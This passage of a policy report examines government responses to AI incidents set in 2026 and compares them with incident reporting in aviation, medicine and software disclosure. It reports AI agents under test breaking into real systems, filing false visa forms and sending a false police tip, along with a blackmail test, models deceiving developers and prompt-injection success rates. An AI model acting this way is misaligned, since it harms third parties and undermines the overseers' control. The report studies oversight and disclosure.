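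| Mid-October | The FTC subpoenas Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | Part of the same inquiry |
| October 15 | The task force assigns an official to design a reporting system | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | NIST had held its workshop in May |
| October 16 | Three agencies publish voluntary practices for handling incidents | Helping labs prevent and respond to incidents | NIST had held its workshop in May |
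| December 7 | The White House asks agencies to ease liability for companies that report cyber threats | Better sharing of information | A 2015 law had offered similar protection |

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says only that the FTC's inquiry began in the summer. The break-ins can't have prompted it if it began in June, but they probably did if it began in August. Even then, the agency could have learned of them from the companies' own announcements rather than from news coverage. The agency issued subpoenas two weeks after confirming the inquiry. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reports that they sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

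The FTC also reportedly planned to seek information from METR, which evaluates AI models. This would give the FTC better evidence for this inquiry, but labs that expect an evaluator's notes to reach a regulator may give evaluators less access in future.

The order of events suggests that press coverage did not prompt officials to act. Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications on Thursday, October 8, and published its own report on Friday, the same day the task force issued its statement. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force gave the statement exclusively to Axios. Officials therefore heard about the incident from the company and used the press to announce their decision.

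The incident involved a few bad forms, which seems too small a problem to explain a demand on the whole industry. In a quieter year, an official might have sent Anthropic a stern letter instead. But by October 2026, Americans had been reading about escaped AI agents for eleven weeks, and the administration had just put its intelligence director in charge of the subject, which helps explain the broader response.

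### What the agencies meant by an incident

At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on the reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but didn't discuss new laws or rules.

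The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which labs test models. The agencies advise labs to give an agent access only to what its task requires, limit its network connections to an approved list, and build ways to stop it quickly. They also advise labs to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in how staff set up systems. The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

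The document defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set. This is broader than a test incident, because it can happen in ordinary use and needn't affect anyone outside the lab. It is also narrower in one respect, because if an attacker has tricked the model with a hidden command, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident.

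Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, welcomes the distinction between a model that was tricked and one that breaks its limits unprompted, since the two can produce similar headlines but need different remedies. Hoefer also values the separate category of near-misses. Unlike a single accident, a record of near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly and which alarming events seldom lead to harm.

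The definition doesn't settle some of the best-known cases, so a lab has some room to keep a case out of the count. In Anthropic's break-ins, the operator had told the models to attack a target that everyone thought was simulated. A lab could argue that its model had followed instructions and that staff had connected it to the wrong network. Anthropic gave a similar account at first, in July, but later withdrew it.

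### From a threat to a safe harbour

Officials called reporting mandatory on October 9, but a week later they made notifying the government voluntary. Aydogan notes that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. In a warning that was not legally binding, the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility.

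Labs may have taken the government's threat seriously even though it named no penalty, because in June the government had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days without any new AI law. But when a threat has no stated terms, a lab can't tell what it must report or how soon. It may send officials many trivial cases, or hold back serious ones until its lawyers have reviewed them.

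Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the administration also preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, although experts doubted that American law covered agents acting by themselves. One difficulty, Fischer and Presta explain, is that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, and in these cases the intruder was a model that nobody had told to enter it.

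Candid reports can expose companies to legal action. A good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly the same information. Similar concerns were raised before the summer's incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that disclosure mandates can produce little useful information and lead to litigation. Jeanmarie, of the policy group The Future Society, replied that a well-designed system would reduce a company's legal risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. That seems right for a company that responded well, but a report showing that staff ignored a warning would do little to help the company's defence.

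By November the task force was discussing legal relief, but accounts of who would receive it conflict. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's site, describes a recommendation that agencies limit AI companies' liability for 12 months because of a "chilling effect" on information sharing. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which relied on the administration's own statement, says officials discussed relief for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks on them. For AI developers, they discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents. Reuters is the better source, and its version implies that legal protection would go to the victims of a rogue agent rather than to the company that built it.

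The memo that followed on December 7 covers companies more generally. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says agencies are to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to volunteer information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies should also propose ways to reduce the liability that can come from reporting. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. The 12 months therefore appear to be a period for the agencies to do this work, not a year of immunity for AI companies, as Emergent reported.

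The memo plans a safe harbour, but agencies have yet to change their rules to create it. It is unclear whether the safe harbour would protect a lab whose own model did the damage, because Stan describes the memo as concerning the threats that companies face.

The disclosure model from earlier shows why a government might want both to penalise concealment and to legally protect labs that disclose their results. With a publicity cost *k* of 1 and no penalty for concealment, the lab withheld two-thirds of its results. If legal protection reduced *k* to 0.5, the lab would withhold half of them. If concealment also carried an expected penalty of 0.25, it would withhold a quarter. But a safe harbour can reduce only the legal part of *k*, so it would have little effect on a lab that fears news coverage more than a lawsuit.

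### Laws that were already in place

Laws passed before the break-ins mostly didn't cover them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident. Two, tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

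California's law makes an exception to that last item for tests designed to elicit the behaviour, so the blackmail of a fictional engineer wouldn't count. The federal definition of a control incident has no such exception.

The state's officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below their reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

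California had long been working on its law, SB 53. Its "trust but verify" approach, in which labs design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims, comes from a report whose draft appeared in March 2025, two months before the blackmail headlines. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem the law tries to solve. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. The law's reporting rules missed the year's most famous incident, and the study recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of the study's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though this recommendation would give both companies more to report.

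The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but it is unclear whether the Act required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reflects this doubt by adding "If We're Lucky" to its title. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property, and the break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. GovAI also criticises the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident.

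The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover began on August 2, 2026. Legislators had set that date two years earlier, independently of the break-ins, but the break-ins gave the Commission its first targets. Accounts differ on how far the Commission has gone. Fischer and Presta wrote in November that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The step Fischer and Presta described was probably a request for information. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research, which could exclude a lab's internal tests from the Commission's powers.

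Britain has relied more on testing than on rules. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test measured what the models could do without active defenders, and a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. The institute can publish results like this within weeks of a model's release, whether or not the model has had news coverage. It isn't a regulator, so any response is up to others. It also needs access to the models. The US government has reportedly asked to test new models first, and if labs agree, the British results may come too late to influence a release.

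### How attention changes an agenda

Political scientists have long known that policy tends to change in bursts. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the best-known account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A small group of officials, experts and companies controls a subject for years, and a favourable public image protects their control. Then the image changes, outsiders take an interest, and the subject moves to committees, courts or agencies that the old group doesn't control. Their main example was American nuclear power, which had received hostile coverage and whose opponents had found new places to challenge it well before the Three Mile Island accident.

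Jones and Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments can attend to only a few problems at once. An office ignores a growing problem until the pressure to act exceeds the effort of changing course, then responds to years of accumulated pressure at once. They found this pattern in the US federal budget, where yearly spending had more tiny and enormous changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would predict.

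The autumn of 2026 fits this account well in some respects. In the 18 days from the accord to the three agencies' practices, officials took more public steps on AI incidents than in the previous six months. These steps included two subpoenas but no new rules. Responsibility for the subject also shifted. In May it lay with standards specialists at NIST, who had a set of slides. By mid-October the intelligence director chaired the task force, a defence undersecretary was designing the reporting system, and reporting had become a national security obligation. But Baumgartner and Jones were mainly interested in lasting changes, and it is too early to know whether these will last.

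Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) offered a more critical theory in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more people talk about a danger, the more examples come to mind, so the danger seems more likely and people talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein describe two ways this spreads. In an informational cascade, people who know little themselves adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people may privately doubt the belief but go along with it to avoid looking callous or foolish.

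An informational cascade can mislead people who all reason sensibly. Suppose 21 legislators take turns saying whether a test result is serious, and beforehand the odds are even. Each has read the report alone, with a 70% chance of judging it correctly, and hears the earlier speakers. If the first two agree, a third who privately disagrees should still go along, because two readings outweigh one. The same is true of everyone afterwards, so their private readings never affect what they say. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third speaker is in the same position as the first.

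The chance that both speakers in a pair are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The legislators therefore end up wrong 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) of the time, or about 16%. If they had voted by secret ballot before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong about 3% of the time.

Kuran and Sunstein's cases include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical dump. They considered the evidence of harm to residents weak, but alarm there in the late 1970s helped bring about the federal law on cleaning up toxic waste. They accepted that cascades can also draw attention to real, neglected dangers. They proposed protecting civil servants better from sudden public demands and giving people an easily accessible scientific database of risks. A well-kept record of AI incidents and near-misses could become a similar database.

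In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues objected to Sunstein's later work on fear. They argued that people judge risks according to their values and social group, and don't simply become alarmed because others are. Concern about extinction rose among American liberals but not among conservatives, which fits this view better than a cascade that affects everybody.

An informational cascade is a poor explanation for what American officials did in October, because they knew about the visa forms at first hand and had less need to rely on what others said. A reputational cascade is more plausible. The officials' statement demanded action from every lab in severe language but set no penalty, as one would expect from leaders who wanted to look firm and hadn't yet decided what to do. But one would expect the same from a task force that was less than two weeks old and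 had no legal power to impose penalties, so the statement alone can't prove the theory.

### Which risks drew action

If publicity decides priorities, well-documented problems that make poor headlines should get less from governments than vivid ones. Four problems allow a rough comparison.

| Problem | Evidence | Government action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models under test entering real systems | Disclosures by labs, victims and a government tester | FTC inquiry, demand for reports, federal practices, questions from the EU |
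| Prompt injection | A trained attacker succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios against Claude Fable 5.1 | NIST consultation on the security of agents |
| Filters against bioweapon help switched off | About 50,000 outside contractors had access for most of a year | Biosecurity is one subject of the report the task force commissioned |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Major attacks on American networks and a fuel pipeline | A 2022 law, with the reporting rule still unfinished |

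The case of the filters that Anthropic staff forgot to switch on best supports the view that officials followed the headlines. Anthropic itself documented the lapse, and the possible harm was far worse than that of a false visa application. But the lapse falls outside the federal definition of a control incident because no agent did anything it shouldn't have. It is also less dramatic than a machine escaping from its makers. The comparison isn't perfect, since nobody is known to have misused the unfiltered models, while the agents did enter other people's systems.

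The fourth row shows how slowly a binding rule can move. Under the 2022 law, companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA had already missed its legal deadline when it promised the rule for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The task force, by contrast, took one day to demand reports from AI labs. AI can't have caused the rule's delay, which began years earlier. The 2022 law followed two vivid attacks, on the software company SolarWinds and on Colonial Pipeline, so vivid events may help much more with passing a law than with finishing its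 regulations.

Prompt injection counts against the theory, because it is among agents' most obvious weaknesses and NIST was consulting on agent security months before the break-ins. The October practices are also full of dull advice about network permissions, logs and checking that monitoring software works. Officials seem to have used the attention from a dramatic event to publish guidance on its ordinary causes. Four hand-picked problems can't establish a pattern either way, but they suggest that publicity influenced what political leaders announced more than what technical staff wrote.

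There is a strong case that officials were closing a real gap in reporting requirements. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's break-ins, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Fischer and Presta use both cases to show that companies were deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. No federal law clearly required them to report, and the state laws didn't cover these cases. Officials would have had good reason to object even without the news coverage. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that the states should act if Congress won't.

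The case that publicity distorted priorities is stronger when it comes to slow detection, which the new measures leave out. News stories report when a company kept quiet, so officials demanded faster reports. The stories seldom focus on how long the company took to notice. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. The state laws count their deadlines from when a developer discovers an incident. Even if those laws had covered the false tip, the police would have heard at most a few days sooner under a 72-hour limit, but could have heard two months sooner with better monitoring at Anthropic.

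## How aviation, medicine and software security handle bad news

A reporting deadline doesn't help when someone notices a fault and keeps quiet about it. Airlines, hospitals and software companies have spent decades trying to get people to report failures that could get them fired or sued, or lose them customers. Researchers have measured some of the results, though seldom with a good comparison group.

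### Reports that the regulator never sees

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

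The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and punishes people who break them, set up a reporting scheme in 1975 but received few reports. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), pilots' organisations had little trust in the agency, and many believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier joint study of near-collisions. In April 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots.

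Pilots who make a mistake, such as flying at the wrong altitude, can report it to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA staff pass it to the authorities with the names attached. Otherwise, they return the strip of the form bearing the pilot's name as a dated receipt, keep no copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. They then publish what other crews can learn from the report. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

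The receipt matters if the FAA hears about the mistake from somebody else. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence, and if the FAA had not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years.

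According to Eisenbraun, reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over in 1976. NASA received about 400 a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. Busier skies and online forms presumably explain some of the later growth. The 1976 jump is better evidence of the handover's effect because it happened quickly. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties under its own scheme, so the change of recipient and the support of pilots' organisations probably mattered more than the waiver.

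An older FAA scheme suggests that the waiver matters too. The agency collected reports of near-collisions from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and it ended the scheme. Neither episode had a control group, and most of Eisenbraun's figures come from testimony to Congress by people who wanted to keep the immunity.

They were testifying because Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, had tried to abolish it in 1979. A single report then protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond said this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, about a quarter of the total, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Supporters replied that in 28% of the blocked cases the FAA hadn't checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed,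 and that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement. The compromise protected only the person who filed the report, and only if that person had no earlier violation.

NASA says it is impossible to know how many crashes the system has prevented. The number of reports is a poor measure of its effect. A similar scheme for charter operators received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists both safer flying and lower participation as possible reasons. If AI labs filed fewer incident reports, that could likewise mean that they had fewer incidents or that they reported a smaller share of them.

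### Declaring a test in advance

Medical researchers can avoid bad news in a different way, by choosing a trial's main measure after seeing the results. If a trial of a heart drug measures deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of an artery, they have a good chance of finding one that improved. A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register on which researchers declare their main measure beforehand.

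*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Twelve of those 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so nearly half might have looked like successes if the researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results.

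The researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so, as Kaplan and Irvin accept, their study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin thought tougher comparisons were an unlikely explanation for the change, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials.

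AI labs are just as free to choose which success rate to publish. If a lab had to register the instructions, the number of attempts and the main measure before testing, readers could compare the system card with the register and see what was missing. Customers could then no longer mistake a hidden result for a test the lab never ran.

Registration wouldn't make a lab run a test it wanted to avoid. Testers also adjust scenarios constantly, as Anthropic did in its blackmail study, so a register of every draft would be useless. It would make more sense to register only the tests a lab relies on when deciding whether to release a model. Models might also recognise a test if they had been trained on a public description of it, so labs may need to give the details to an outside body that keeps them private until the test is over.

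### Admitting mistakes to patients

Hospitals have long feared that admitting a mistake invites a lawsuit. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its investigation found an error. When it found no error, it explained why and contested the claim. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

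| Measure | Before the programme | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle or close a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The records also didn't show whether each claim began with an admission by the hospital or with a complaint. The hospital had its own medical staff and insurance company, so it could accept blame more easily than a hospital that has to persuade independent doctors and an outside insurer. The safest conclusion, which the team also drew, is that the hospital began admitting its errors without increasing its claims or costs.

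Even that modest result is evidence that an organisation can be candid without a safe harbour. Michigan's programme didn't rely on immunity, and the hospital paid when it was at fault. But the hospital admitted fault to patients, not to the press, and it usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. The closest equivalent for an AI lab would be to call a company whose server its model had entered, explain what happened and offer to pay for the damage. That might prevent a lawsuit, but it wouldn't keep the story out of the news.

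### Surgeons with a public score

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Supporters hoped that patients would choose better surgeons and that poor surgeons would improve. Analysts adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that the records didn't capture. A surgeon could therefore lower their published death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die.

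Earlier studies found large improvements in New York, but they covered only patients who had the operation and so missed those whom surgeons had refused. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) also followed elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, since hospitals have little control over who has one. They used about 1.77 million records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

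After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, judging by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole were no healthier, so the surgeons' choice of patients must have changed. Bypass operations increased, but only among healthier people. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%. In a separate survey that the team cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the scores had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

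The scores did some good, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which the team used as a rough sign of quality. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the scores left patients worse off on balance, at least in the short run. That conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing else pushed the two states away from the national trend at the same time. The harm to sicker patients still appeared when the team compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

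A public ranking of AI labs by how often attacks succeed would create similar incentives, and a lab has more control over its tests than a surgeon has over who falls ill. A lab could lower its score by allowing attackers fewer attempts. An outside body could prevent this by giving every lab the same test, but a lab could still train its model to refuse anything that looked remotely dangerous. The model would then turn away a security engineer with a legitimate question about an attack, as a surgeon might turn away a frail patient, and the refusal would count as an improvement in the ranking.

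### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can publish it immediately, which alerts both users and attackers, or tell only the maker, who may then do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they fix the flaw by then, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

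In July 2025, Project Zero said it would also try telling the public that it had reported a flaw, within about a week of the report (Willis, 2025). The notice names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. An AI evaluator could likewise announce that it had found a serious fault in a particular model and would publish the details by a certain day. The lab would have time to respond but couldn't hide the result.

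In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether public disclosure puts pressure on software vendors by comparing how quickly they patched disclosed and undisclosed flaws. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The main difficulty is that people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed data the team had released, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws went unrepaired for longer than private ones, perhaps because finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and makers repaired those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blog concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to repair. But it may have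 this result backwards. In the kind of statistical model it used, a positive coefficient normally means a faster repair, and its average effect for private reporting was positive. The re-analysis therefore shows why selection matters but doesn't confirm the original finding.

A repair deadline also assumes that the maker can fix the flaw. Sinha and colleagues point out that many AI weaknesses have no known fix, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They suggest longer deadlines, coordination among more parties, and treating each type of attack as a class of weakness with many examples. When the 90 days ran out, a tester who had found a prompt injection could publish the type of attack and its success rate but withhold the exact wording.

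AI has also strained the older system. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported in July that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few maintainers. Greg (2026), on a security mailing list, quotes the developer Jeremy Stanley describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI. Stanley also worried that maintainers who use public chatbots to write repairs might leak secret flaws into the models' training data. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic now tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. An agency that demanded a report of every odd action by an AI agent could soon need to pace those reports in the same way.

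### How AI labs compare

The biggest obstacle to copying the aviation system is the small number of leading AI labs. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from pilots of airlines and air taxis, so an individual pilot is hard to identify. Aviation organisations had NASA remove the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft from its database before they would support the system. But a description of what an AI model did would often be enough to identify the lab. Anonymity could still protect the engineer who forgot to disconnect a test network, because a lab has many engineers. NASA's system therefore suits reports by a lab's staff better than reports by the lab itself.

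Aviation, medicine and software security have enough events for researchers to see trends. Even Michigan, a single hospital system, faced about 39 lawsuits a year before its programme began, so a large fall stood out. AI labs disclosed only a handful of break-ins in 2026, and a drop from four to two the following year could easily be luck. Near-misses are much more common, so a change in their number is less likely to be luck.

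A legal duty to report incidents needs an agreed definition of an incident, and so does any count that compares one lab with another. NASA's voluntary system works without one because it accepts any report that somebody thinks worth sending. The federal definition of a control incident may not cover the break-ins of 2026, but a voluntary system could start collecting such cases while officials argue over the wording.

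AI also lacks an independent body like NASA to receive reports. The federal task force that demanded reports in October answers to the White House, and under the state laws, reports go to officials who work for the same governments that can penalise a lab. An evaluator such as METR can't punish anyone, but no regulation protects what it learns, and the Federal Trade Commission reportedly planned to ask it for information. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs and evaluators agree in advance on what happens when the law compels an evaluator to hand over its findings. Such an agreement could settle who gets told and when, but a private contract can't override a subpoena. Only legislators or regulators could offer the protection that pilots have.

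AI test results are also harder to compare than surgical results. A death after surgery means the same thing in every hospital, yet the surgeons' scores still misled people because the patients differed. AI labs can use different tests and define success differently. Until an outside body runs identical tests, a lab's results are more useful for tracking its own models over time than for comparing them with other labs' models, provided it keeps the instructions and the number of attempts the same.

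### Protecting the people who test

Most of these rules concern organisations reporting their own failures. Outside testers face a different risk, because trying to make a commercial model misbehave may break the company's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a study by cutting off access, without suing anyone.

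Software security offers a partial precedent. American copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on software, but it exempts security research, and that exemption comes up for renewal every three years. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to join the security community and use its established rules. Others prefer separate centres for handling AI flaws because they think AI is too different from ordinary software. Using the existing system would be quicker, but a security team that can handle a stolen password may have no procedure for a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

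No study has measured whether such promises increase AI testing or the publication of bad results. The aviation record supports protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes, but the FAA's experience with blank forms shows that a broad promise can easily become a routine way to avoid punishment. A safe harbour for AI testers would need similar limits. It could cover a researcher who finds a way past a model's safeguards and tells the lab, but not one who uses that method to read customers' files.

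Protection for labs that test their own models would need a further limit. Aviation's safe harbour doesn't cover accidents, so a pilot who reports a crash to NASA can still be penalised for it. On the same principle, a lab could be protected when it reports that a model nearly escaped from a test, but not when the model has already damaged another company's system.
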